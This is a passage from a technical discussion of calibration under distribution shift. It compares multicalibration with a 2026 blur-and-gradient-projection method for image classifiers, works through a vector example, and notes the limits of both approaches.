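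Multicalibration on the mathematics problems would not by itself guarantee calibration on these tests, because no reweighting of mathematics problems produces trivia questions. The transfer argument could apply only if the confidence score used features that both kinds of question share, such as answer length. Even then, the chance of a correct answer would have to depend on those features in the same way for both, or the group functions would have to cover the change.

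A recent method for image classification uses no groups. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, assume that shifts mostly change fine detail, such as noise and texture, while shapes stay the same. In each pass through the training data, they blur a random share of the images, which encourages the network to rely on shapes.

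Blurring also makes the network underconfident on ordinary source images. The method therefore computes two gradients at every step: g_main for the classification loss on all the images, and g_cal for the calibration error on the unblurred ones. If their dot product is negative, following g_main would make source calibration worse, so the method replaces it with

g_main − (g_main · g_cal/‖g_cal‖²) g_cal.

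For example, if g_main is (1, −1) and g_cal is (0, 1), the result is (1, 0). This removes the harmful part of the step and keeps the rest. For small steps, calibration error on the source then does not rise, up to second-order terms. The method needs no penalty weight, but the analyst still has to choose how many images to blur and how strongly.

They report a 40% reduction in calibration error on the Camelyon17 tissue images, which come from different hospitals. But the theorem covers calibration only on the source distribution, and improvement on the target depends on whether the shift affects fine detail more than shape. MC-PseudoLabel instead makes its assumption through the group functions, which define a set of target distributions on which an exactly multicalibrated predictor is calibrated. The published experiments do not show which approach works better, because MC-PseudoLabel was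 tested on regression and the other method on image classification.
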